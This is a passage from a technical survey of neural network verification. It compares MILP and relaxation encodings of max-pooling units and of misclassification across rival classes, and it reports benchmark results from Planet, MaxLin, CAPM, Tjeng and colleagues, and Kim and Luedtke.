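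PRIMA's method extends to groups of max-pooling units, but the experiments Müller and colleagues list cover networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Groups of pooling units are harder to handle because each unit has several inputs. PRIMA describes the inputs of k single-input units with 3^k − 1 constraints, or 26 for a group of three. Two non-overlapping 2×2 pooling windows have eight inputs, so the same scheme would need 6,560 constraints.

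Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, report that their tool WraAct computes hull approximations for functions including sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling about 400 times faster than PRIMA's method on average, with half as many constraints. It handles up to eight input dimensions within 10 seconds, which would cover two separate 2×2 windows but not a single 3×3 window, which has nine inputs. According to the WraAct project page, the output consists of linear inequalities that other verifiers can use, so an encoder could add them to a MILP.

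*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that one multi-neuron relaxation exactly bounds the output of a ReLU network that computes the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. It also proves that no multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for every network, so these relaxations do not replace branching in general.

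## Replacing a maximum by ReLUs, and the measured cost of max-pooling

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can still handle max-pooling, because one ReLU is enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + max(a − b, 0).

The maximum of two inputs a and b equals ReLU(a − b) + b. If a is larger, the ReLU outputs a − b and the sum is a; otherwise, the ReLU outputs 0 and the sum is b. Repeating this step gives the maximum of any number of inputs.

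### Trees and chains of comparisons

For four inputs, a tree compares two pairs and then the two winners:

- p = x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0)
- q = x4 + max(x3 − x4, 0)
- y = q + max(p − q, 0)

A chain compares x1 with x2, the larger value with x3, and the larger of those two with x4. Each comparison uses one ReLU and eliminates one input, so both the chain and the tree need m − 1 ReLUs for m inputs. The tree has ⌈log₂ m⌉ levels, while the chain has m − 1. For a 3×3 window, both use eight ReLUs, on four levels in the tree and eight in the chain.

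Each unstable ReLU needs one binary variable, so a 2×2 window needs up to three and a 3×3 window up to eight. The selector encoding uses four and nine, or three and eight if the encoder replaces one selector with 1 minus the sum of the others. The two encodings therefore need almost the same number of binary variables.

For two inputs, the ReLU encoding also has the same constraints as the selector encoding. If z is the ReLU's binary variable, the upper bounds on y are y ≤ b + (u_a − l_b)·z and y ≤ a + (u_b − l_a)(1 − z), where z = 1 selects a.

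With more inputs, several settings of the ReLUs can describe the same outcome. A tree over four inputs has 2³ = 8 settings for four possible winners, because when x1 wins, the comparison between x3 and x4 can go either way. A 3×3 window has 256 settings for nine winners. But the search can leave irrelevant comparisons open. Once it has fixed x1 ≥ x2 and p ≥ q, the output is exactly x1, even if the comparison between x3 and x4 is still relaxed. Establishing any winner in a tree over a 2×2 window therefore takes two splits. In a chain, it takes one split if the winner is the last input and three if it is either of the first two, so it may help to put the most likely winner last.

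Whether bounds make a comparison stable depends on which inputs the encoder pairs. In the earlier window with ranges [2, 5], [1, 4], [0, 1.5] and [−1, 3], x3 can never be the maximum. A tree that pairs x3 with x4 still has three unstable ReLUs, including the one for x3 − x4, which lies between −3 and 2.5. If the encoder drops x3 first, only two ReLUs remain.

ReLUs have an advantage when the inputs are weighted sums of the same values. The verifier already has to bound the difference a − b, where shared terms cancel. In the earlier example with x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the ReLU is therefore stable and needs no binary variable. A selector encoding avoids the binary variable only if the encoder computes its constants from differences, as Anderson and colleagues do.

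### What a ReLU network needs to compute a maximum

In *The Power of Max Pooling Layer*, Šíma and Cabessa use the same identity to determine how large a ReLU network must be to replace a pooling unit. Their network computes the maximum of n nonnegative numbers with n ReLUs in ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 layers, and every weight is 1 or −1. Of these ReLUs, n − 1 make the comparisons and one produces the output. The output ReLU is always active because the maximum is never negative, so a MILP needs at most n − 1 binary variables. For a 2×2 window, this construction uses four ReLUs, while earlier ones, which used 4(2n − 1), needed 28.

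The saving depends on skip connections, which carry b around the ReLU that computes max(a − b, 0). A verifier that expects every value to pass through a ReLU needs a small change. Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, originally had no support for max-pooling. To include it in their comparisons, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, wrote

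max(x1, x2) = max(x1 − x2, 0) + max(x2 − l2, 0) + l2,

where l2 is a lower bound on x2. The second ReLU only passes x2 on to the next layer. Its input is never negative, so it adds no binary variable.

Šíma and Cabessa prove that a two-layer ReLU network cannot compute the maximum of three or more nonnegative numbers, even with skip connections. Two convolutional layers therefore cannot exactly replace a max-pooling layer.

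They also give a network whose depth does not grow with n, but it uses about n² ReLUs for every two layers. With four layers, a 2×2 window takes 21 ReLUs. This network works only if the largest input exceeds the next distinct value by at least a minimum fraction of its own size. Inputs stored as 16-bit integers meet this condition with weights of up to 256 in four layers, or about 16 in six. A verifier treats inputs as real numbers, which can be arbitrarily close together, so no fixed set of weights is exact for all of them.

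### How loose the relaxation becomes

If four inputs with bounds 0 and 1 all equal 0, each ReLU on the first level of the tree receives a difference of 0. That difference has bounds −1 and 1, so the relaxation allows an output of up to 0.5, and both p and q can be 0.5. The last ReLU then receives a difference of 0 and can add 0.5, which gives y = 1. The true maximum at this point is 0, but the relaxation allows 1, the highest value the maximum can take anywhere in the box, so it gives no useful upper limit here. With eight inputs, a third level adds another 0.5 and y can reach 1.5, unless the encoder also includes the known bound y ≤ 1.

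The chain does slightly better. Its intermediate results can reach 0.5 and 0.75, and its output 0.875. The limit for m inputs is 1 − 1/2^(m−1).

The table compares these values with those from the selector encoding and the convex hull. Its last column uses the three inputs left in the earlier window after x3 is removed, with ranges [2, 5], [1, 4] and [−1, 3].

| Encoding | Highest y, four inputs in [0, 1], all at 0 | Highest y, three inputs with unequal ranges, all at their lower bounds |
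|---|---|---|
| Tree of ReLUs | 1 | 3.29 |
| Chain of ReLUs | 0.875 | 3.29 |
| Selectors, one constant per input | 0.75 | 3.36 |
| Convex hull (the true maximum here) | 0 | 2 |

Selectors are tighter in the first example and slightly looser in the second. When the ranges are unequal, each ReLU gets constants suited to the two values it compares, while the usual selector constraint for an input uses one constant for all the other inputs. Using a separate constant for each of them removes this disadvantage. Adding the sum inequality from the previous section to a tree or chain of ReLUs makes the result exact in both examples. This is possible because the inequality involves only the inputs and the output.

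### A reported gain from using ReLUs

Bunel and colleagues report in a footnote, without figures, that their specialized verifiers performed better when they replaced a maximum by ReLUs than when they handled it directly. This maximum was part of the property for two networks that classify digits, not a pooling unit, and it selected the highest margin among the rival classes. Their MILP baseline, MIPplanet, kept the selector encoding.

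ReLUs might help even with a looser relaxation. Splitting a maximum by which input is largest creates one case per input, so nine rival classes give nine cases, each with its own relaxation to solve, while splitting a ReLU creates only two. Branching also becomes simpler when every choice has the same form. BaBSR, Bunel and colleagues' best method for larger networks, estimates in a single backward pass how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound. Its formula applies only to ReLUs, so the replacement lets BaBSR rank the comparisons inside the maximum alongside all the other units.

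However, the remark is weak evidence about pooling, because a network has only one maximum over its classes but may have thousands of pooling units, whose errors can accumulate through later layers. It also does not cover MILP solvers, which have their own branching rules and cuts.

The published comparisons between BaBSR and MIPplanet do not settle the matter, because the two methods also branch differently. On the larger classifier, with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR solved clearly more of the 1,000 properties within an hour. On a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs, BaBSR was faster on easy properties, but MIPplanet did slightly better on the hardest ones.

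### The CollisionDetection benchmark

Ehlers introduced one of the few early benchmarks with a pooling layer, in which a small network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs describe the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle turns. A layer of 40 linear units feeds max-pooling units with four inputs each, followed by 19 ReLUs and two outputs.

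For each of 100 example situations, Ehlers searched for the largest change in the inputs that leaves the prediction the same. The search repeatedly halved the range from 0 to 0.05 until the answer was accurate to within 0.002, which took five verification problems per example, or 500 in total. Because the search closes in on the point where the prediction changes, the property being verified only narrowly holds or fails in some of the problems.

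Ehlers' verifier, Planet, combines linear programming with a SAT solver, which searches over true-or-false choices. Each pooling unit has one true-or-false variable per input, exactly one of which must be true. Setting the variable for input x_i to true adds the equation y = x_i to the linear program, where y is the unit's output. Planet also uses bounds to infer some choices without solving a linear program. Suppose a pooling unit takes the larger of two ReLU outputs, one between 0 and 1.5 and the other between 0.1 and 2. If the search puts the first ReLU on its flat piece, its output is 0, so the second input must be the maximum. When a set of choices is impossible, Planet looks for a smaller subset that is also impossible and excludes it from the rest of the search.

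Ehlers compared Planet with the MILP solver Gurobi and the general-purpose logic solver Yices, each with a limit of one hour per problem. With only the plain constraints, Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical. When Ehlers added Planet's linear relaxation and its tighter bounds, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most problems, and Yices improved but remained slower than Planet. This is direct evidence that a better relaxation helps a MILP solver on a network with max-pooling. It does not show how much of the gain came from the pooling constraints, because Ehlers added constraints for the ReLUs at the same time.

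By 2020, the benchmark had become easy. Bunel and colleagues ran it on one processor core and found that most methods solved all 500 problems within about 10 seconds. Three of the fastest treated the pooling layer in different ways:

- Planet split each pooling unit by its winner.
- Reluplex used the version with ReLUs.
- MIPplanet used selectors, with bounds from Planet's relaxation.

Two methods that split the input box instead of the units also did well, which is plausible with only six inputs. A method that split ReLUs and recomputed every bound after each split was much slower. A direct encoding that left the relaxation to Gurobi returned several false counterexamples. The fastest methods differed so little that the benchmark cannot show which encoding of a maximum is best.

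### A larger pooling layer in Planet

Ehlers also tested Planet on a digit classifier with much larger pooling windows. The classifier had 48 pooling units with 16 inputs each, followed by 18 ReLUs. This gives 16^48 × 2^18 = 2^210 combinations of pooling winners and ReLU pieces (the paper gives 2^162, apparently a slip). The pooling layer accounts for 192 of the 210 factors of 2. Replacing each pooling unit with 15 ReLUs would have added 720 ReLUs to the existing 18, and Ehlers cites avoiding such replacements as a reason to support max-pooling directly.

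Solving time depended strongly on how close the property was to the boundary between true and false. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that an image of a 3 could not be misclassified as a 4 when each pixel away from the border could vary by 8% of its range. At 12%, it timed out after four hours.

In a second test, Ehlers searched for any image that the network classifies as a 2 by a given margin. Planet found one with a margin of 20 in about 4 minutes and one with a margin of 30 in 33 minutes. It proved in under 5 minutes that no image reaches a margin of 50. For a margin of 35, neither Planet nor Gurobi with the added constraints found an answer within four hours. These tests ran on an ordinary laptop with 2017 software, but they show that a network with only 48 pooling units could be hard to verify.

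### MaxLin: one upper limit from two inputs

Later work on max-pooling mostly used faster, incomplete methods, which may fail to prove a true property. MaxLin, the 2024 method by Xiao and colleagues that considers a ReLU and the pooling after it together, bounds each pooling unit with one linear function from above and one from below. Let x_i be the input with the highest upper bound, and let u_j be the second-highest upper bound. The upper limit is

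y ≤ u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

If l_i is at least u_j, x_i is always the maximum, so MaxLin sets y = x_i. For the lower bound on y, it uses y ≥ x_k, where x_k is the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

For the earlier window, the upper limit is y ≤ 4 + (x1 − 2)/3. For four inputs between 0 and 1, it is y ≤ 1, which is no tighter than the limit from the tree of ReLUs when all inputs are 0. Its advantage is that it takes almost no time to compute.

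Xiao and colleagues measured the largest perturbation for which a verifier could prove robustness. They used MaxLin's bounds in the verifier CNN-Cert and compared them with CNN-Cert's own bounds and those of Ti-Lin, which minimizes the error of the pooling unit alone. The table gives averages over ten images per network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to the stated fraction of its range.

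| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | Minutes per image, MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 38 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 186 |

The first row shows the largest improvement in the paper, 111% over CNN-Cert and 49% over Ti-Lin. On the Tiny ImageNet network, which has about 700,000 units, the improvement over Ti-Lin was only 4%. All three methods took similar time. There were only ten images per network, so small differences may not mean much.

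In a second framework, MaxLin certified perturbations up to 62% larger than the verifier DeepPoly did. It also beat 3DCertify, which searches many candidates for a good upper limit, on 10 of the 11 networks, and was up to five times faster.

MaxLin also works for PointNet, a classifier for three-dimensional point clouds that takes a maximum over all the points. It proved robustness for 74% of the test objects with 16 points each, 48% with 64 points and 4% with 256. The networks differ in other ways too, but the trend suggests that a maximum over very many inputs is hard to handle with a single linear bound.

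### CAPM: a chain of ReLUs in a fast verifier

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, apply the chain of ReLUs to incomplete verification. Their method starts with M_0 = 0, which is safe because the pooled values come from ReLUs, and then computes

M_j = M_(j−1) + max(x_j − M_(j−1), 0)

for each input. It relaxes every ReLU in the chain and bounds the margin through the dual of the resulting linear program. A dual solution gives a valid bound even if it is not optimal, and CAPM obtains one with a backward pass through the network instead of calling an LP solver.

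To save time, CAPM bounds each difference x_j − M_(j−1) using only the ranges of its two terms, so it loses the cancellation of shared inputs that ReLUs can offer. Computing time grows in proportion to the window size.

Bai and colleagues added max-pooling layers to six standard test networks and checked 100 images on each. The table shows the share of images proved robust and the average time per image for some of the MNIST networks. PRIMA is the multi-neuron method from the previous section.

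| Network and training | Perturbation | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 0.03 | 65%, 1.1 s | 40%, 9.5 s | 79%, 230 s |
| Small, adversarial | 0.04 | 84%, 2.0 s | 53%, 8.2 s | 85%, 150 s |
| Medium, fast adversarial | 0.03 | 88%, 4.2 s | 88%, 10 s | 96%, 35 s |
| Large, standard | 0.01 | 73%, 338 s | 86%, 1,493 s | 86%, 5,560 s |

PRIMA proved at least as many images robust as CAPM did on every MNIST network in the comparison, but took much longer. On CIFAR-10, CAPM proved more images robust and was faster. On the small network with a perturbation of 0.0024, it proved 87.5% of the images robust, compared with 26% for PRIMA and 25% for DeepPoly. On the large network, PRIMA needed 6.5 days for 100 images, and CAPM was about 40 times faster.

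These results show that a chain of ReLUs can be good enough in practice, even though its relaxation is far from the convex hull. They do not isolate the effect of the chain, because the tools also bound ordinary ReLUs differently. DeepPoly's original bound for max-pooling is also a weak baseline, as the Ti-Lin results in the previous section showed.

### Complete verifiers on pooling networks

Both 2024 papers also tested α,β-CROWN and found that it performed poorly on max-pooling. Bai and colleagues built three MNIST networks to fit α,β-CROWN's requirements for pooling layers, the smallest with fewer than 10,000 parameters. CAPM proved 66% to 97% of the images robust, depending on the network and its training, while α,β-CROWN proved 0% to 37%.

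This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the percentages for α,β-CROWN measure only its initial bounds. Bai and colleagues counted an image as unproved whenever α,β-CROWN needed branch and bound, since the search took more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. The memory use and time are still evidence that pooling made verification harder for α,β-CROWN, which handled much larger networks without pooling.

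Xiao and colleagues compared MaxLin with three stronger verifiers on 100 images and one CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling. The three were α,β-CROWN, ERAN with multi-neuron relaxations, and MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. Across perturbations from 0.0007 to 0.0011, MaxLin's certified accuracy was up to 9.1% higher than that of α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, and up to 3% higher than ERAN's. It was also up to 96 times faster than α,β-CROWN. When MaxLin also used multi-neuron relaxations for the ReLUs, its lead over α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB grew to as much as 15.2%, but it lost much of its speed advantage.

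An incomplete method can outperform a complete one only when the complete one stops before finishing its search. The results suggest that the bounds for pooling were too loose for the search to finish. They apply to the 2024 version of α,β-CROWN and may not hold for the version that won the 2026 competition.

### Strided convolutions instead of pooling

The problem does not arise in many standard test networks because they have no pooling layers. Bai and colleagues had to add pooling layers to the networks they took from earlier work. They also point out that the DenseNet and ResNeXt models used to test the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN contain no max-pooling.

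A convolution can shrink a feature map without pooling if its filter moves two positions at a time. The digit classifiers in Bunel and colleagues' experiments do this twice, reducing 28×28 pixels to 14×14 and then to 7×7. A strided convolution is affine, so the shrinking adds no binary variables.

The larger of these classifiers has 16 maps of 14×14 values, 32 maps of 7×7 values and a layer of 100 units, or 4,804 ReLUs in total. To get maps of the same size from ordinary convolutions and 2×2 max-pooling, the network would need 4,704 pooling units. If the encoder merges each pooling unit with the ReLUs before it, the result is a maximum of four values and 0, which takes four ReLUs. The program would then have up to 18,916 binary variables instead of 4,804.

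Designers may have chosen strided convolutions just because modern image classifiers use them. The two versions would also learn different weights, so bounds could remove more binary variables from one than from the other. The difference in solving time could therefore be larger or smaller than this count suggests.

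## Misclassification as a choice among classes

A ten-class classifier is robust on an input box if, throughout the box, the correct class's logit is larger than the first of the other nine logits, and the second, and so on for all nine. A counterexample is an input in the box where at least one of those nine logits is at least as large as the correct class's, so the search for one involves nine conditions joined by "or". A program's linear constraints must all hold at once, so on their own they can only express "and". Encoding the "or" requires binary variables or more than one program.

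*A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* attributes the "or" to the set of safe outputs, which it says cannot be encoded in a single linear program. The safe set is actually an intersection of half-spaces, one for each rival class. The "or" comes from the complement, which is a union of half-spaces and is the set the program has to search.

As an example, suppose that the last hidden layer has two units, h1 and h2, each between 0 and 1, and that the output layer computes these logits:

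| Class | Logit | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 + h1 + 2·h2 | [3, 6] | |
| Rival 1 | 1 + 4·h1 | [1, 5] | −2 + 3·h1 − 2·h2 |
| Rival 2 | 2.5·h2 | [0, 2.5] | −3 − h1 + 0.5·h2 |
| Rival 3 | 2 + 1.8·h1 + 0.2·h2 | [2, 4] | −1 + 0.8·h1 − 1.8·h2 |

At h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, the correct class has a logit of 4 and rival 1 has 5. If any input in the box produces these two values, the network is not robust.

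*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB, a standard format for specifications, only supports questions about whether a solution exists, so whoever writes the specification has to negate the property by hand. Someone who negates each comparison but keeps the "and" instead of changing it to "or" asks for an input at which every rival class scores at least as high as the correct one. If one rival never does, the verifier would report a proof even if another rival can win.

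### Forcing one named class to win

Making one particular class win is again an "and" of conditions, because that class has to beat each of the others. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, look for the smallest total pixel change needed to make a network classify a digit as a fixed wrong digit, such as a 0 as a 5. They require the wrong digit's output to be at least 20% larger than each of the other nine, which takes nine linear constraints and no selectors.

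The problem was still hard without selectors. The largest network in these tests had only 70 ReLUs in five hidden layers. The solver CPLEX finished 67% of the problems within 300 seconds when Fischetti and Jo tightened the bounds beforehand, and 7% when they did not.

The 20% rule relies on outputs never being negative, which holds here because the output layer also applies ReLUs. With ordinary logits, a target at −1.1 would satisfy the rule against a rival at −1, although the target is lower. Requiring a fixed difference, such as 0.2, avoids this and also excludes the tie where all ten outputs are 0, which the 20% rule allows.

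A robustness check only needs some rival class's logit to reach the correct class's logit, which takes one constraint per rival. That rival need not have the highest logit, because if a third class does, the network still misclassifies the input.

### Ties

A MILP cannot express strict inequalities, so it matters whether the property or its negation contains one. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires the smallest difference between the correct logit and a rival's to be greater than 0 for robustness. The negation is that some rival's logit is at least as large as the correct one, which a MILP can express exactly. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) also count a tie for the highest logit as a misclassification, by leaving the predicted class undefined and treating an undefined prediction as misclassified.

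Tjeng and colleagues define both robustness and counterexamples with strict inequalities, so a tie satisfies neither definition. A MILP that accepts ties as counterexamples encodes the exact negation of their robustness definition.

Real software always picks a class, even when the top scores tie. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) encodes a rule under which the chosen class must score at least as high as every lower-numbered class and strictly higher than every higher-numbered one, so the highest-numbered class wins a tie. NumPy's argmax instead returns the lowest-numbered one. Under either rule, the rival class's number determines whether a tie with the correct class counts as a misclassification.

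To exclude harmless ties, an encoder could require the wrong class's score to exceed the correct class's by at least a small δ, such as 0.0001. A proof would then not rule out margins between 0 and δ. Accepting every tie as a counterexample is safer because it can cause a false alarm but never a false proof.

The problem disappears when scores are integers, because "greater than 0" then means "at least 1". This applies to logic gate networks that score each class by counting the ones among its output bits, and to binarized networks with integer weights and biases in the last layer. Ties are also much more likely in these networks than in networks with real-valued weights.

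### Three encodings of the "or"

Let f_c be the correct class's logit, f_k the logit of rival k, and m_k = f_k − f_c its margin. The simplest encoding uses one MILP per rival. Each MILP contains the whole network and adds the constraint m_k ≥ 0. The network is robust if every MILP is infeasible.

A result for one rival class does not extend to the others, so the tests by Anderson and colleagues, which used one random rival per image, could compare solving times but not prove robustness. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) similarly defines the search for an adversarial example as finding the smallest change that makes the model choose a given class k. The distance to the nearest misclassified input is the size of the smallest such change across all rival classes.

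A second encoding covers all rivals in one program by computing the largest rival logit, r, exactly, as in a max-pooling unit. The constraints are r ≥ f_k and r ≤ f_k + (U_k − l_k)(1 − s_k) for every rival k, with selectors s_k that sum to 1. Here l_k is a lower bound on f_k, and U_k is the highest upper bound among the rivals other than k.

The solver maximizes r − f_c, and the network is robust if the maximum is negative. The largest margin, r − f_c, is then the single output of an extended network. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), any common verification query can be rewritten for a network with one output.

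The third encoding uses the selectors without computing the maximum:

- m_k ≥ −M_k(1 − s_k) for every rival k
- the selectors s_k sum to 1

Here −M_k is a lower bound on m_k. If s_k = 1, the first constraint becomes m_k ≥ 0, so rival k scores at least as high as the correct class and the input is a counterexample. Conversely, every counterexample has m_k ≥ 0 for some k. Setting s_k to 1 for one such k and the other selectors to 0 satisfies all the constraints, because every other margin is at or above its lower bound.

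For nine rivals, this takes 10 constraints instead of 19. Encoding the maximum exactly requires both upper and lower limits on r, but the search only needs the upper limits, which stop r from exceeding the selected logit. The lower limits, r ≥ f_k, are unnecessary because a value of r that is too low can never create a false counterexample. Dropping them and setting r = f_c turns the upper limit on r into the constraint of the third encoding, with U_k − l_k as the constant.

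This gives a second valid choice for M_k. When s_k = 0, some other rival's output is at least f_c, so f_c is at most U_k, while f_k is at least l_k. The encoder can use the smaller of the two constants. Smaller constants can noticeably tighten the relaxation, which matters more than saving nine constraints in a program with thousands of ReLUs.

### How the relaxation weakens with more classes

Separate programs have no selectors to relax, but in the third encoding the LP relaxation can divide the choice among all K rivals by setting each selector to 1/K. If the constant M is the same for every rival, each margin then only has to be at least −M(1 − 1/K). For M = 6, this is 0 with one rival, −3 with two, −5.33 with nine and −5.97 with the 199 rivals of a TinyImageNet classifier. The last requirement is hardly stricter than the bound of −6 that always holds.

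The selectors can also be unequal. Each constraint allows s_k up to 1 + m_k/M_k, and a point is feasible in the relaxation if these limits sum to at least 1. When all the margins are negative, this holds exactly when the average of −m_k/M_k is at most 1 − 1/K. With nine rivals, the relaxation therefore excludes a point only if the margins are, on average, more than 89% of the way from zero to their lower bounds.

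In the example, subtracting the lower ends of the rivals' ranges from 6, the upper end of the correct class's range, gives the constants 5, 6 and 4. With these constants, the first relaxation accepts every combination of h1 and h2, so the output-layer constraints exclude none of them. Even at h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, where the correct logit is 5 and the highest rival logit is 2.5, the selectors can be as large as 0.2, 0.58 and 0.3, which sum to more than 1.

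Branching fixes this, because setting a selector to 1 restores the full constraint m_k ≥ 0. If the solver branches on all nine selectors first, it reaches nine cases, one per rival, after solving up to 17 linear programs. Separate queries start from the same nine cases. If the solver branches on ReLUs first, it may have to repeat the choice among classes in every part of the search.

### Dropping classes that cannot win

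The encoder can avoid much of this by removing rivals before the search. In the example, rival 2 can be removed because its logit is at most 2.5 and the correct class's logit is at least 3. The comparison must be strict if ties count as failures.

Rival 3 is harder to remove. Its range, [2, 4], overlaps with the correct class's range, [3, 6], and subtracting the bounds gives a margin of up to 4 − 3 = 1. No input can reach that margin, because it would require h1 = h2 = 1 for the rival and h1 = h2 = 0 for the correct class at the same time. Bounding the margin −1 + 0.8·h1 − 1.8·h2 directly gives at most −0.2, at h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so rival 3 cannot win.

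Only rival 1 remains, with a margin between −4 and 1. The program needs only the constraint −2 + 3·h1 − 2·h2 ≥ 0 and no selectors.

Removing these classes tightens the relaxation even though neither could win. If h1 and h2 can each take any value between 0 and 1, the possible pairs form a square. With all three rivals, the relaxation excludes none of this square. Removing rival 2 raises the excluded share to 18%, and removing rival 3 as well raises it to 92%, which is every point that is not a counterexample. Keeping rivals 1 and 3 but using the smaller constants U_k − l_k, which are 3 for both, would exclude 50%, the same as with the exact maximum.

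Like the difference between two pooled values, the margin is itself a weighted sum. If the output layer computes f_k = w_k·h + b_k, it is

m_k = (w_k − w_c)·h + (b_k − b_c).

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) bounds this sum directly to get tighter bounds during training, and calls the technique "elision of the last layer". *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) does the same. The bounds are again tighter because some units have effects on the two classes that partly cancel.

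Better bounds on the individual logits cannot replace this step, because even exact ranges of the logits are not enough to decide robustness. In the example, the logit ranges of rival 3 and the correct class are exact for h1 and h2 between 0 and 1, but they overlap even though the correct class always wins. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes that the exact ranges of the logit differences are enough to decide robustness.

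If several rival classes remain after interval arithmetic, the verifier can maximize each one's margin over the LP relaxation of the whole network, which takes one linear program per class. A separate query for any of these classes would start by solving that class's linear program anyway, so the work is not wasted if the encoding later uses separate queries.

Tjeng and colleagues apply their elimination rule for pooling inputs to all the classes, so it can also eliminate a rival class that always scores lower than another rival. If a rival's lower bound is at least the correct class's upper bound, every input in the box is a counterexample and no search is needed.

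### How many classes dropped out in practice

Tjeng and colleagues tested five classifiers of digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1, and report the average number of the ten classes that their bounds eliminated per image.

| Network and training | Classes eliminated | Unstable ReLUs | All ReLUs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, provable bound | 6.57 | 121 | 4,804 | 3.52 s |
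| Fully connected, adversarial | 4.77 | 55 | 400 | 3.69 s |
| Large convolutional, provable bound | 6.87 | 312 | 48,064 | 46.33 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 3.14 | 546 | 4,804 | 135.74 s |
| Fully connected, semidefinite bound | 0 | 298 | 500 | 312.43 s |

Tjeng and colleagues conclude that solving time depends more on the number of classes left and the number of unstable ReLUs than on network size. These figures don't show how much each number contributes. Of the two small convolutional networks compared in the first section, the slower one had more classes left and four and a half times as many unstable ReLUs. Tight bounds reduce both numbers, and none of the tests turned off class elimination alone.

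Results for the other networks in the paper suggest that the number of unstable ReLUs affects verification time more than the number of classes eliminated. Tjeng and colleagues trained and tested the small convolutional network at a perturbation size of 0.4. The bounds eliminated only 2.67 classes, but the network had 173 unstable ReLUs and verification took 5.07 seconds. For the large convolutional network, trained and tested at 0.3, the bounds eliminated 5.43 classes, but 576 ReLUs were unstable and verification took 98.79 seconds.

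The slowest network in the table is the best evidence that remaining classes add to verification time. It took almost seven times as long as the large convolutional network, even though the latter had a slightly larger number of unstable ReLUs. But the two networks also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison is weak too.

### One query or many

Separate queries repeat some work, but they can share the bounds on the hidden units. These bounds do not depend on the rival class, so the verifier can compute them once. This saves a lot of time when computing the bounds takes up most of the run. For the fastest network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.52 seconds, of which 3.44 went to the bounds and 0.08 to the MILP. Eight more searches of the same length would add about 0.6 seconds if the bounds were reused, and about 28 seconds if they were recomputed each time.

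Running a separate search for each rival class repeats more work on harder problems, where each search takes longer. Two rivals may depend on the same unstable ReLUs, and separate searches then have to split those ReLUs twice. A single search can use one split for several rivals, but only while their selectors are not yet fixed, which is when the relaxation is weakest.

A counterexample for any one rival shows that the network is not robust, so separate queries should start with the rival whose relaxed margin is highest. If the network is robust, the verifier has to finish every query. The queries are independent and can run in parallel, so that the total wait is the time taken by the hardest one. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation, however, and a MILP solver may already use every processor core for a single query.

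Separate queries also give useful partial results. If eight rule out their classes and the ninth times out, only one class could still cause a misclassification. A single program that times out may return only an upper bound on the largest margin.

A single program has an advantage when the verifier needs the exact worst margin. If the solver finds a margin of 2 for one rival, it can discard any case where another rival's relaxed margin is below 2. Separate searches can do this too if the verifier passes the best margin from one to the next. A yes-or-no answer doesn't require passing margins between searches, because the threshold is always 0.

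### A linear objective for many classes

The most direct comparison comes from binarized networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden units have only two possible outputs. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, compare nine separate programs with one program that chooses the rival itself. Instead of the big-M constraints above, their single program applies Balas's method from the section on tighter maxima to the output layer. Each rival k has its own copy v_k of the last hidden layer h, whose units they encode as 0 or 1:

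- h = v_1 + … + v_K
- 0 ≤ v_k ≤ s_k for every unit and every rival k
- the selectors s_k sum to 1

In simplified notation, the solver maximizes

Σ_k [(w_k − w_c)·v_k + (b_k − b_c)·s_k].

When s_k = 1, the objective is the margin of rival k. The copies replace products of selectors and hidden units, which would make the objective nonlinear. Kim and Luedtke declare the copies as binary variables, but the constraints already force them to be 0 or 1 when the selectors and h are integers.

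This objective gives the tightest linear upper bound on the largest margin that can be derived from only the ranges of the last hidden units. In the example with rivals 1 and 3, its relaxation excludes 87% of the square, compared with 18% or 50% for the selector encoding. As with pooling, the drawback is size, since nine rivals and 100 units in the last hidden layer require 900 copied variables.

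Kim and Luedtke trained nine networks on handwritten digits and tested ten images per network at several perturbation sizes, measured as the sum of the changes to all the pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The time limit was 3,600 seconds for the single program and 400 seconds for each of the nine separate programs. The table gives average times for four of the networks, calculated with a variant of the geometric mean, and shows in brackets how many problems reached a time limit.

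| Hidden units per layer | Problems | Nine programs | One program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 60 | 153 s (3) | 29 s (0) |
| 200, 100 | 57 | 722 s (12) | 111 s (0) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 56 | 987 s (18) | 287 s (8) |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 18 | 2,852 s (13) | 711 s (3) |

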